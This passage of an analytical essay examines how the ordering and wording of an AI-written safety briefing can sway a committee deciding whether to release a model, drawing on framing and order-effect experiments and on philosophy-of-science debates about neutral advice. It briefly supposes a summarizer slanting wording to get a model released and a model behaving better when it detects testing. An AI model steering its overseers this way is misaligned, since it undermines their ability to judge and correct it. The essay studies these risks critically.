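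Readers may also infer something from the order itself. In an experiment by Barnett and colleagues, participants judged whether five sticks averaged more than five inches. One contestant earned money if they answered "longer" and another if they answered "shorter", and each contestant revealed one stick. When the two sticks were equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the second had more influence. But some participants also considered why a contestant had chosen to show a particular stick first. In one sample, people who expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence saw a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer". Although the stick was longer than average, they rated "longer" at 37.5, where 50 meant undecided, evidently because they concluded that the contestant had nothing better. A page that opens with a trivial pass could likewise worry a reader who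 assumes that the summarizer put the best evidence first.

### The "First Impressions" experiment

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reading an AI summary before or after customer reviews. In the preregistered experiment, 278 adults in the United States considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and half read the reviews first. After each stage, they rated their attitude to the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

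The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and every participant saw all four combinations. The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries and reversed the judgments by hand, for example by changing a camera's autofocus from fast to slow. They measured a source's influence as the change in a participant's rating immediately after the participant read it, counting movement toward the source's verdict as positive influence.

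The table converts their estimates into points on the five-point scales.

| Hypothesis | Attitude | Likelihood of buying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries move ratings toward their own verdict | 0.64 | 0.61 | Supported |
| Negative summaries move ratings more than positive ones | 0.46 more if shown second, 1.19 more if shown first | 0.35 more if shown second, 1.05 more if shown first | Supported |
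| Summaries move ratings more than reviews do | 0.10 less when the two agree | 0.12 less when the two agree | Not supported; differences not significant |
| Summaries prevail when the two conflict | 0.69 less than reviews | 0.63 less than reviews | Reversed |
| The source seen first has more influence | Average shift 0.25 larger with the summary first | Average shift 0.22 larger with the summary first | Reported as supported |

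The advantage of negative summaries may partly reflect the scale. If the seller's description had already left people with a good opinion of the product, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

The test in the last row is weaker than it looks because it would miss an advantage of coming first that was equal for both sources. It compares the sources' average influence when the summary came first with their average influence when the reviews came first, and an equal advantage would leave these averages the same. In a more informative follow-up analysis, which the researchers had not planned, the reviews had about the same influence in either position, while the summaries had much more when they came first. At an average prior rating, a summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points if it came before the reviews and 0.39 points if it came after them.

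Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's judgment and that only the reviews could displace an existing anchor. Another possible explanation is that people who had just read four reviews reasonably expected a summary of reviews to tell them little new. When the two sources conflicted, the summary left attitudes unchanged in 46 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for the reviews.

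Participants also underestimated how much the summaries affected them. After each product, they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, and usually put the reviews first. In about 28 percent of cases, a participant ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved the rating more, which Wang and colleagues call "unrecognized reliance". The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5 percent. They did not plan this analysis in advance either, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, since people can be swayed by something they find unhelpful. But if the result holds, asking committee members whether the summary influenced them will not reveal much.

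### A page that opens with passes or with failures

The experiment's task, buying garbage bags for a friend, differs from a release decision. The reversed summaries were also starker than real ones, which usually mix praise and complaints. Most importantly, the experiment varied the order of two sources, whereas a summarizer orders findings within one briefing. The experiment therefore applies most directly to a committee that reads an AI summary before the test reports behind it. That committee may give the summary more weight than one that reads the reports first, particularly if the summary is negative.

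The belief-adjustment model is more relevant to the order within the page, but its prediction depends on how the committee works. Suppose the page has seven passes and the cyberattack failure. If members discuss each result in turn and revise their views as they go, the failure should lower their opinion most when it is at the bottom of the page. The same is probably true if they judge once at the end, because safety results are complex and eight is a short series. If they read all 40 results in one sitting, they may tire and barely notice a failure near the end.

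Some members won't finish even a single page. For someone who reads only the top three lines, the order determines which findings they see, and they will miss a failure listed eighth. This is probably the strongest reason to put serious failures near the top, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how people form beliefs.

### Shuffled and fixed orders

A committee can stop the summarizer from choosing the order by shuffling the results separately for each member. Each member is still just as susceptible to order, but they are no longer all pushed in the same direction. In the example with two results, if three members of a six-person committee read each order, three would end up at 37.5 percent and three at 62.5 percent. Their average is 50 percent, the right answer for someone who started at 50 percent and read two equally strong, opposite results. If members who saw different orders regularly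 disagree, the committee also learns that order is affecting its judgment, which would be hard to discover if everyone read the same version.

Shuffling makes the findings less convenient to discuss and sometimes harder to understand. Members can't refer to "the third result" unless each result keeps a fixed label, and a finding may appear before another that explains it. Some members will see the cyberattack failure last. Shuffling also does little for an executive who decides alone. She could reread the page in reverse, but her first impression may persist.

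A committee could also reorder the page to counteract the bias it expects. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes a search interface that reordered documents to correct for primacy, and the order effect disappeared. But a committee that guessed the direction of the bias wrong would make the effect worse.

A fixed severity scale is easier to use. The committee ranks the tests by how much harm a failure could cause before anyone sees the results, and the page lists results in that order whether the model passed or failed. The cyberattack test always comes first and the rudeness test last. The summarizer can't move a serious failure down the page, and members comparing two models can find each result in the same place. Publishing the ranking should also stop readers from treating a weak result at the top as the summarizer's best evidence.

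The review of cognitive biases suggests putting the most relevant items first so that, if readers favor what comes first, their extra attention goes to the items that deserve it. Where recency has the stronger effect, though, this order gives extra weight to the rudeness test, which comes last. A fixed order pushes every reader in the same way, but that doesn't necessarily make it neutral. It can also separate findings that belong together. For example, a warning that the model behaves better when it detects a test belongs beside the passing results it casts doubt on, even if the scale would put it elsewhere.

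Printing the totals at the top also weakens order effects, because readers take in the good and bad news almost at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that shopping sites show the AI summary only after some of the customer reviews. A committee could likewise read a few test transcripts before it opens the briefing. This would take more time, and someone would have to select the transcripts.

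## Framing: how the same finding is worded

A summarizer that reports the totals still has to choose how to word them. It could truthfully write "the model passed 34 of 40 tests", "the model failed six of 40 tests" or "the model had three times the failures expected of a safe model".

The first two contain the same information, because a reader can turn either into the other by subtraction. Psychologists call the first a gain frame and the second a loss frame. The third relies on the earlier calculation, in which a safe model has a 5 percent chance of failing any given test and so fails two of 40 on average. It gives readers a normal result to compare against but leaves out the totals, so "three times" could also mean three failures where one was normal. The summarizer could instead have compared the model with an unsafe one, which fails eight of 40 on average, and said just as truthfully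 that it had a quarter fewer failures. Few readers would guess from either comparison that this record leaves the model about 8 percent likely to be safe.

Doctors face the same choice when they describe a drug's benefit. If a drug lowers the yearly chance of a heart attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, they can say that it halves the risk (the relative reduction) or that it lowers the risk by one percentage point (the absolute reduction). In 2011, Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of such wordings for Cochrane. People thought a benefit was larger, and found it more persuasive, when they read the relative reduction instead of the absolute one.

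### Gains and losses

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the best-known experiment on framing. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 people read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
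|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will be | 72% |
| Loss | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so both groups had the same options. Yet most of the first group avoided the gamble, and most of the second took it.

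Kahneman and Tversky had published an explanation, prospect theory, two years earlier. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters slightly less to them than the one before. The gain wording sets the reference point at everyone dying, and the loss wording sets it at nobody dying. In a common version of the theory, saving x people has a value of x^0.88. (Tversky and Kahneman later estimated this exponent from choices about money, so it is only a rough guide here.) Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the certain option wins. For deaths, the same formula gives −195 for 400 certain deaths and −186 for a two-thirds chance of 600, so the gamble looks less bad. The theory also includes loss aversion, which means that losses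 weigh more than equal gains, but this multiplies both negative numbers by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged.

Most framing effects are smaller than this one. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers, with nearly 30,000 participants, found a small to moderate effect overall.

Expertise seems to offer little protection against framing. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, business students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some patients die during surgery, but more are alive after five years than with radiation. When participants read survival rates, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent when they read death rates. The doctors were about as susceptible as the patients.

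The effect of wording on a release committee depends on whether it describes one option or the outcomes of all of them. Irwin Levin and colleagues separated these cases in 1998. Describing a single thing negatively usually makes people like it less, so a committee that reads "failed six" should be less inclined to release the model than one that reads "passed 34". Describing every outcome as a loss, as in the disease problem, makes people more willing to gamble. Emphasizing the customers and revenue the company would certainly lose by waiting could therefore make the committee more willing to risk a release. A summarizer that used negative language throughout would not necessarily lead the committee to a cautious decision.

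### What the choice of words gives away

The review *Framing Effects* explains that psychologists commonly take these results as evidence that people decide incoherently. They argue that a rational person should make the same choice after reading either of two equivalent descriptions.

*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that framing effects don't always show that people are irrational. Two sentences can be logically equivalent, meaning each is true whenever the other is, and still give a reader different information, because she can learn something from which one the speaker chose. The paper calls two frames "information equivalent" only if the speaker's choice between them tells the reader nothing relevant to her decision. Framing effects show irrationality only if the frames are information equivalent.

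Their account builds on a pattern in how people talk that Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson described in 2003. Speakers tend to describe a mixture by whichever part exceeds a reference point, such as its earlier or usual level. People are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty a moment ago, and "half empty" if it was full.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether listeners pick up on this. They gave participants a full cup of water and an empty one, and had them pour half the water into the empty cup. The experimenter then asked for either the "half-full" cup or the "half-empty" one. Both cups now fitted both descriptions, but participants were more likely to hand over the cup that had started out full when asked for the "half-empty" one. The phrase conveyed information about the cup's past beyond its literal meaning. Other researchers have since replicated the result in Dutch.

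The same reasoning applies to numbers. Shoppers rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two explanations. The traditional one is that "lean" has pleasant associations, which would make the preference a bias. The other is that shoppers take "75% lean" to imply that beef is usually less lean, which would be a sensible inference given how people write labels. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes how people similarly rate a medical treatment more favorably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die. A patient might reasonably suppose that a doctor who talks about survival thinks the survival rate is good.

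A reader of a safety briefing can draw this kind of inference too. Suppose the summarizer knows how other models did on the same 40 tests, but the committee doesn't and thinks this record is equally likely to be better or worse than usual. Suppose also that summarizers write "passed 34 of 40" for 80 percent of records that are better than usual and 40 percent of those that are worse, and otherwise write "failed six of 40". A committee that reads "passed 34" should then put the chance that the record is better than usual at 67 percent, while one that reads "failed six" should put it at 25 percent, even though both phrases report the same result.

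On this account, a summarizer barred from making recommendations can still convey an opinion through its wording, and a reader can be right to infer that opinion. McKenzie and two colleagues reported in 2006 that people similarly took default options, such as being an organ donor unless they opt out, as a sign of what the policymaker thought they should do.

Whether such an inference helps the committee depends on why the summarizer chose the words. If it wrote "failed six" because other models fail two, a committee that reads disapproval into the phrase moves closer to the decision it would make on the full record, because the wording partly makes up for the missing comparison. But a summarizer that wants the model released can write "passed 34" for that reason alone, and a committee that trusts the wording will draw a false conclusion. An AI summarizer might also have copied the phrase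 from the developer's test report, or learned in training that test results are usually given as passes. The committee would then infer a judgment that the summarizer never made.

The leakage account fits descriptions of a single thing better than it fits the disease problem, where it is less clear what "200 people will be saved" implies about the alternative. The two explanations may well be true of different readers, but they predict the same steering, and the committee can rarely tell which one applies.

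### Spin in research abstracts

The studies described so far changed a few words in artificial problems. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2014) instead ran a randomized trial with real research summaries and expert readers. They collected 30 cancer-trial abstracts whose conclusions made the new treatment sound beneficial, although it had not done significantly better on the main outcome. Researchers call this "spin". The team then rewrote each abstract without the spin, concluding plainly that the treatment was not more effective than the comparison.

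Three hundred clinicians who had published trials each read one abstract, half of them a version with spin and half a version without. They rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The shift was modest, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Clinicians who read the versions with spin also thought the trials were less rigorous, so some of them evidently noticed a problem, but on average they still rated the treatment as more likely to help.

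This is good evidence that the way a summary presents a disappointing result can sway experts. It is weaker evidence about wording alone, because spin often emphasizes a secondary outcome or leaves out figures for the main one, and both are forms of selection. The trial also measured beliefs rather than decisions, and a clinician whose rating rises from 2.9 to 3.6 probably still wouldn't prescribe the drug. The effect may not be general. Kiyomi Shinohara and colleagues ran a similar online trial in 2017 with more than 500 clinicians, using abstracts about psychiatric treatments, and found that overstated conclusions made no clear difference to what readers believed.

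However, a committee that meets every month would read many briefings. A shift too small to change most decisions would still change those where the committee was close to its threshold.

### How often AI summaries change the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI summaries change the tone of their sources. Language models summarized news interviews and Amazon product reviews, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over the models tested, a summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42 percent of cases.

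That figure probably overstates the problem. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched reviewers' own star ratings for 92 percent of a sample of 500 reviews. If it also mislabelled 8 percent of the summaries, and its errors were independent, the two labels would differ in up to about 15 percent of cases even if no summary changed the framing. The true error is probably smaller, because a review and its summary are similar and GPT-4o-mini will often mislabel both in the same way. Still, in the paper's earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, summaries by three of the four models changed the label of only 14.5 to 16 percent of reviews.

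The earlier version also breaks the changes down by direction. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries for three models and 21 percent for the fourth. Changes from neutral or negative to positive were rarer, at about 4 percent for every model. With news interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. So if anything, these summaries toned down praise rather than consistently flattering their subjects.

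The experiment on human readers used only summaries chosen for their extreme changes in framing, which are rare. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy the products. In a reply to a peer reviewer, Alessa and colleagues explained that every summary in this test had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

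Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy the product in 83.7 percent of cases after reading the summary and 52.3 percent after reading the original. The research paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures, 84 and 52. The relative increase was about 60 percent. The mix-up is a small example of framing, and unusually, it makes the researchers' result look weaker than it was.

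The university's article, by contrast, overstates the effect when it applies the 32 percent to AI review summaries in general. If about 4 percent of summaries become positive, and each raises purchases by 31 percentage points, the average effect over all summaries is a little over one point. The more common changes from positive to neutral would presumably reduce sales. A small average is little reassurance to a release committee, though, because one bad summary can lead it to approve the wrong model.

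Turning a negative review into a positive summary is also more than framing, because the summary misrepresents the review. The experiment shows that readers follow a distorted summary, which few people would doubt. It did not test whether they would follow an accurate summary that was worded favorably. The researchers also did not compare the AI summaries with summaries by people. When a reviewer raised this, they replied that human summarizers could not work at the scale at which companies use AI.

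Asking the models to keep the tone did little. When one Llama model was told to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the sentiment of the text, its rate of changed labels went from 14.5 to 15.2 percent on reviews and from 21.9 to 21.0 percent on interviews. Current models may do better, since all those tested were small or are now old, among them GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3. But the two newest, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the label more often than the Llama models did.

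### Rhetorical misalignment

A measure of the harm that wording does should leave out the harm from false or missing facts. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, propose one. They imagine two people who read the same message. One is perfectly rational and gets all the information out of it, and the other is a real reader. Each makes a decision, and each decision has an expected payoff. If the real reader's payoff is lower, Cheng and colleagues call the message rhetorically misaligned, and the size of the gap is the cost:

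cost of the wording = expected payoff of a rational reader − expected payoff of the actual reader

In the release decision, suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one is worth −3, and refusing is worth 0. The committee should then release any model that is more than 75 percent likely to be safe, as in the earlier calculation. A rational committee that reads "passed 34 of 40" works out that the model is 8 percent likely to be safe, refuses, and gets 0. An actual committee might think an 85 percent pass rate sounds high and release the model. Its expected payoff is 0.08 × 1 − 0.92 × 3, or about −2.7, so this wording leaves it 2.7 worse off than the rational committee. If the same committee would have refused after reading "failed six of 40", it would have got 0, as the rational committee does.

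The measure differs from steering because it doesn't compare the briefing with the full record. If a page left out the cyberattack failure, a rational reader and an actual one could make the same mistake, and the gap between them would be zero. The measure also attributes all of a reader's mistakes to the wording, including those she would make with any wording. Isolating the effect of wording requires comparing the gaps for two different wordings.

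Cheng and colleagues first looked for the problem in 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answers. Over 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7 percent to 57.5 percent. But in 2.81 percent of cases, averaged over the models, participants changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. This rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6 percent for a small open model.

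Some of the participants' explanations do suggest that wording affected their answers. In one case, the patient had a build-up of earwax but could hear well. A participant who had answered correctly switched answers because they read in the AI analysis that the wax might be contributing to "undiagnosed hearing loss".

However, the study cannot show how many of the harmful changes had such a cause. The researchers prompted each model to recommend the most appropriate treatment decisions, and the sample analyses include a likely diagnosis (both are in the paper's appendix). Participants were therefore reading advice, and many followed it. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 58.9 percent showed deference to the AI as an expert. Participants who started out correct were also nearly twice as likely to switch to a wrong answer when the model was wrong as when it was right (10.3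 against 5.6 percent), which looks more like over-reliance than framing. Nobody read the same analysis in a different wording, so content, advice and phrasing all varied together.

A second part of the paper tries to hold the content fixed, but it uses simulated readers. The researchers built a common pool of medical facts for each question, and each of the eight models wrote from it. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then answered the questions twice, once told to reason by Bayes's rule and once told to exhibit the human biases on a list. With text from the five larger models, the "rational" reader's accuracy was within one percentage point of the "biased" reader's. With text from the three small models, it was 3 to 6 points higher.

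Simulated readers told to be biased are a poor guide to how a committee would behave. The content also seems to have varied between texts. The rational reader answered 93.6 percent of questions correctly from one model's text and 74.9 percent from another's. A truly rational reader should do equally well with the same facts however they are worded, so either some texts left facts out or the simulated reader was not very rational. On this evidence, the stronger models' wording does little harm, at least on exam questions with one right answer.

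The researchers' attempt to write neutrally also shows how hard it is to change tone without changing content. They had a language model rewrite each fact in a plain style. "A perfect match for Gilbert Syndrome" became "consistent with Gilbert syndrome". A sign that was "pathognomonic" for ALS, meaning that it occurs in no other disease, became "characteristic" of ALS. The new versions are calmer but make weaker claims. A summarizer that changed "the model reliably gives working attack instructions" to "the model's answers are consistent with attack assistance" would likewise make the finding less alarming, but it would also omit the evidence that the instructions work and that the model gives them reliably.

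### Stating both figures

The usual remedy for gain and loss frames is to state both, as in "the model passed 34 tests and failed six". The summarizer then doesn't have to choose a frame, and so can't hint at a view through that choice.

The best support for this in people comes from the disease problem. Its certain option, "200 people will be saved", gives only half of the outcome. It leaves out the 400 who die, and some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. The gamble gives both halves. In 1995, Kühberger reported that the framing effect vanished when the certain option was also described in full. This suggests that paired figures help human readers, though a hypothetical epidemic is very different from a release decision.

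In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to put savings into a friend's startup. Each scenario gave either the chance that the plan would turn out well or the matching chance that it would not, and the models answered yes, no or uncertain. Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the answer in 32.4 percent of cases, but it turned a yes into a no, or the reverse, in only 0.63 percent. The most common change was from uncertain to no. For example, a model might be uncertain about a plan with a 40 percent chance of success but advise against it when the user mentioned a 60 percent chance of failure instead.

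The researchers then had three of the models answer prompts that gave both probabilities in one sentence. The share of answers that changed fell from 34.2 percent to 6.7 percent. Telling the models to work out the missing probability themselves only reduced it to 22.8 percent.

Much of the larger drop follows from the design of the test, because including both probabilities makes the gain and loss versions of the prompt identical. The models were therefore answering the same question twice. Models asked the same question repeatedly gave different answers 7.1 percent of the time, which accounts for all the disagreement that remained. The result shows that models give more consistent advice when the wording is standard, but not that the advice is better, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show that a standard wording that put the failures first would have produced the same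 answers.

The experiment also had no human decision-makers. Three annotators rated how the models' answers came across and found that loss-framed questions drew advice that made the plans sound riskier. So the framing of an AI system's input can carry over into what its reader sees. If a developer's test reports describe results only as passes, an AI summarizer may write a more reassuring briefing than it would if the same results were described as failures. A committee could guard against this by requiring both pass and failure figures in the test reports as well as in the briefing.

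A committee given paired figures still needs both reference points to compare them with, for example "six failures, where a safe model would average two and an unsafe one eight". The chance of the result under each assumption would be even more useful. In the simple calculation, about 1 percent of safe models and 12 percent of unsafe ones would fail exactly six of the 40 tests, and that ratio lowers the committee's probability that the model is safe from 50 percent to 8 percent. Readers who know what is normal also have less reason to infer it from the summarizer's choice of verb. Real testers seldom have such figures, because nobody knows how often a truly safe model would fail.

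Some wording has no complement to print beside it, the way a failure rate has a success rate. For example, "the model gave working instructions for a cyberattack" and "the model gave instructions that a skilled attacker could already have found online" might both accurately describe the same failed test. A summarizer could include both sentences, but would still have to decide that the second was worth including and which one to put first.

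## Whether any summary can be neutral

The summarizer still has to decide whether to tell the committee that a skilled attacker could have found the same instructions online. Critics of neutral summaries argue that such decisions always bring in the summarizer's values.

1. A summary leaves out part of the full record.
2. The summarizer keeps the findings that are most relevant to the decision.
3. A finding's relevance depends on what the reader is deciding and on how bad each possible mistake would be.
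4. So the summarizer has to judge how bad the mistakes would be, and that is a value judgment.

Every summary leaves things out, but the argument that no summary can be neutral still has gaps. A summarizer could pick findings at random instead of by relevance. If it does pick by relevance, it could rely on the reader's view of how bad mistakes would be instead of its own. The argument's central claim, that relevance depends on how bad mistakes would be, is much harder to reject. Philosophers of science have argued over a version of this claim since the 1950s.

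### Rudner on accepting a hypothesis

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

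How sure we must be that a batch of vaccine is good before using it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that using a contaminated batch is k times as bad as discarding a good one, and that p is the probability that the batch is good. Using the batch has an expected loss of (1 − p) × k, and discarding it has an expected loss of p. Using it is therefore better only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). This threshold is 99 percent if k is 99 and 90 percent if k is 9.

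Whether a finding is relevant can depend on how sure the reader needs to be before acting. Suppose a new test result lowers the probability that a batch is good from 99.5 to 97 percent. That result reverses the decision of someone who requires 99 percent to accept the batch, but makes no difference to someone who requires 90. A summarizer with room for one more finding can't tell whether this one matters without some idea of how serious a mistake would be.

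Scientists often set the standard of evidence by habit. Many treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. He thought scientists should be precise about which value judgments they were making rather than give up on objectivity, because those who ignore these judgments still make them, but haphazardly.

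### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) argues that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead.

His main example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the batch is 95 percent likely to be good, but the physician requires a probability of 99 percent and the veterinarian 90. If the scientist accepts the batch as good, the physician gets the wrong answer, and if the scientist rejects it, the veterinarian does. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. But if the scientist reports "95 percent", each can make the right choice.

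This is the best philosophical case for an evidence-only briefing. It also explains how a reader can act without anyone first declaring a hypothesis true. In another of Jeffrey's examples, a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If she would enjoy skating as much as she would hate getting wet, she should try the ice, even though she can't be sure it will hold.

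Rudner had anticipated the reply. A scientist who reports that the probability is 95 percent, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that it is 95 percent, and accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal.

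Jeffrey's answer works reasonably well for private beliefs. A person can be 95 percent confident that a batch is good without deciding to accept a statement about her confidence. Dressel (2022) similarly argues that inductive risk need not force value judgments on an ideal scientist who reasons by Bayes's rule. Jeffrey's answer works less well for a briefing, because whoever writes "95 percent" has chosen to write that rather than something else.

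Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, used this difference between private and public decisions to repair Rudner's argument. Steele also argued that advisers have to convert their beliefs into the form in which policymakers receive advice, which may not match those beliefs. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, for example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, and "likely" means at least 66 percent. Suppose advisers think the chance of worse droughts in a region is between 85 and 95 percent. If they write "very likely", they may overstate the danger, and the government may build a reservoir it doesn't need. "Likely" fits their estimate, but readers may reasonably infer that the advisers would have written "very likely" if they could, and so underestimate the danger. To choose between the terms, the advisers have to consider whether a needless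 reservoir is worse than a water shortage.

Writers could avoid that choice by printing the range, but they may also be unsure of its ends. Philosophers call this higher-order uncertainty, and in principle it has no limit, but in practice it often stops mattering. If the true probability for the vaccine could be anywhere from 93 to 97 percent, the physician still discards the batch and the veterinarian still uses it. The uncertainty matters only to a reader whose threshold falls inside the range. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* (Frank 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about Jeffrey's ideal, which it considers achievable where scientists' choices of method add little higher-order uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the figures. Frank did not think that climate science met these conditions.

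### Claims hedged beyond reasonable doubt

Scientists sometimes can't give a probability. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argued that they can still keep moral and political values out of their findings by weakening each claim until the evidence establishes it beyond reasonable doubt, as firmly as it establishes that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. A scientist who can't forecast a policy's effects can list effects that are consistent with current knowledge, rule out others, and admit that the list may be incomplete.

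Betz was responding mainly to the philosopher Heather Douglas, who had examined research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. The researchers had to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to use a model in which small doses are harmless. Douglas argued that these choices required them to weigh the harm of needless regulation against the harm of more cancer. Betz replied that they could report the results under every reasonable choice. He pointed to the IPCC's guidance for authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. What authors report ranges from a statement that scientists understand a process poorly, at the lowest level, to a full set of probabilities at the highest.

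Betz seems mostly right about single sentences. "If small doses are harmless, the data fit this estimate" is very hard to get wrong, however much dioxin matters. But a study with ten two-way choices of method has 1,024 possible combinations, and hedging across all of them may give a range of results too wide to help anyone. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists can hedge too much, since they have a duty not to "pass the buck" when decision-makers need their judgment. The philosopher Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, adds that hedging gives up information for certainty. Someone has to decide how much information is worth giving up, and that again depends on how bad the mistakes would be. Setting one high standard of proof for every claim doesn't help either. According to Elabbar, in *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice*,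 philosophers generally agree that the choice of standard must itself be justified by values.

*Policy relevance and neutrality* recounts that the IPCC's 2007 report excluded some extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were highly uncertain. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that officials responsible for coastal cities would want to know about a possible rise of seven metres or more, even if it was unlikely. Betz could reply that the report should have called such a rise possible. But a summary can't list everything that is possible, so the IPCC would still have had to decide that this possibility was worth including.

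Betz's defence is therefore strongest for individual claims. He shows how scientists might justify each one without value judgments, but a summarizer also has to choose which claims to include. *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice* (Elabbar, 2023) makes this point by comparing scientific advisers to museum curators, who have to choose which few objects to display even if every label is truthful. Because inductive risk concerns the chance that a claim is wrong, a theory of inductive risk alone does little to address true claims left out for lack of space.

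### The IPCC's claim to neutrality

The IPCC is a good test case because it describes its work as neutral on policy and has to summarize an enormous literature. Elabbar describes how much it leaves out. During the panel's fifth assessment, its authors could not assess roughly 80 percent of the new peer-reviewed climate research. The first drafts of 12 of the 16 chapters on reducing emissions exceeded their page limits, and some authors had to cut more than half of their text. In the fourth assessment, the summary for policymakers reduced eight chapters on regional risks to a single table.

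The panel openly considers importance when making these cuts. For example, authors typically leave out very uncertain claims unless they involve "areas of major concern". This is sensible, but it is also a value judgment, because nobody can identify a major concern without a view of what would be bad.

In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (2017), Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown concluded that the panel's claim to be neutral was seriously misleading, and that the resulting misunderstandings had damaged the panel's reputation. The panel can avoid prescribing a policy and still take a position on whether the world has a problem. A report that describes the dangers of warming and several ways to limit it leaves governments a choice, but makes inaction look worse than they might have thought.

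In related work from the same year, Havstad and Brown also rejected the idea that scientists could defer all the value judgments to governments. Scientists make many such judgments early on, when they choose data and models, and later results depend on them in complicated ways. A government reading the summary can't easily undo them. This objection also applies to a proposal that Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, developed with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. They proposed that the IPCC act as a map-maker, showing governments several routes to their goals, with the consequences of each, and letting them choose.

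Many of the routes in the fifth assessment relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide. Nobody had shown that this would work on the necessary scale. Some critics thought the modellers had included it to keep official climate targets looking achievable. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen argued that the panel had acted as a "corridor-maker", narrowing the routes that governments considered. *Policy relevance and neutrality* notes that the technology has since appeared in national plans. That doesn't prove the report was the cause, because governments might have been looking for such a technology anyway.

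Governments have also disagreed about what a neutral picture would look like. The IPCC's "burning embers" diagram uses deepening colours to show how risks grow as the world warms. An American reviewer thought one version too prescriptive, while a German reviewer wanted more discussion of two degrees as a possible limit. When governments met to approve a later summary, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the diagram's dotted lines so that it would "appear scientifically neutral". Without the lines, the diagram draws less attention to any particular temperature, but it is less useful to a government that has already chosen a limit and wants to know what that limit would mean.

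### Four candidates for a neutral briefing

If choosing findings by relevance brings in values, a summarizer could try another method or use only the reader's values. The release committee, whose one-page briefing draws on 40 test results, could ask for any of four things.

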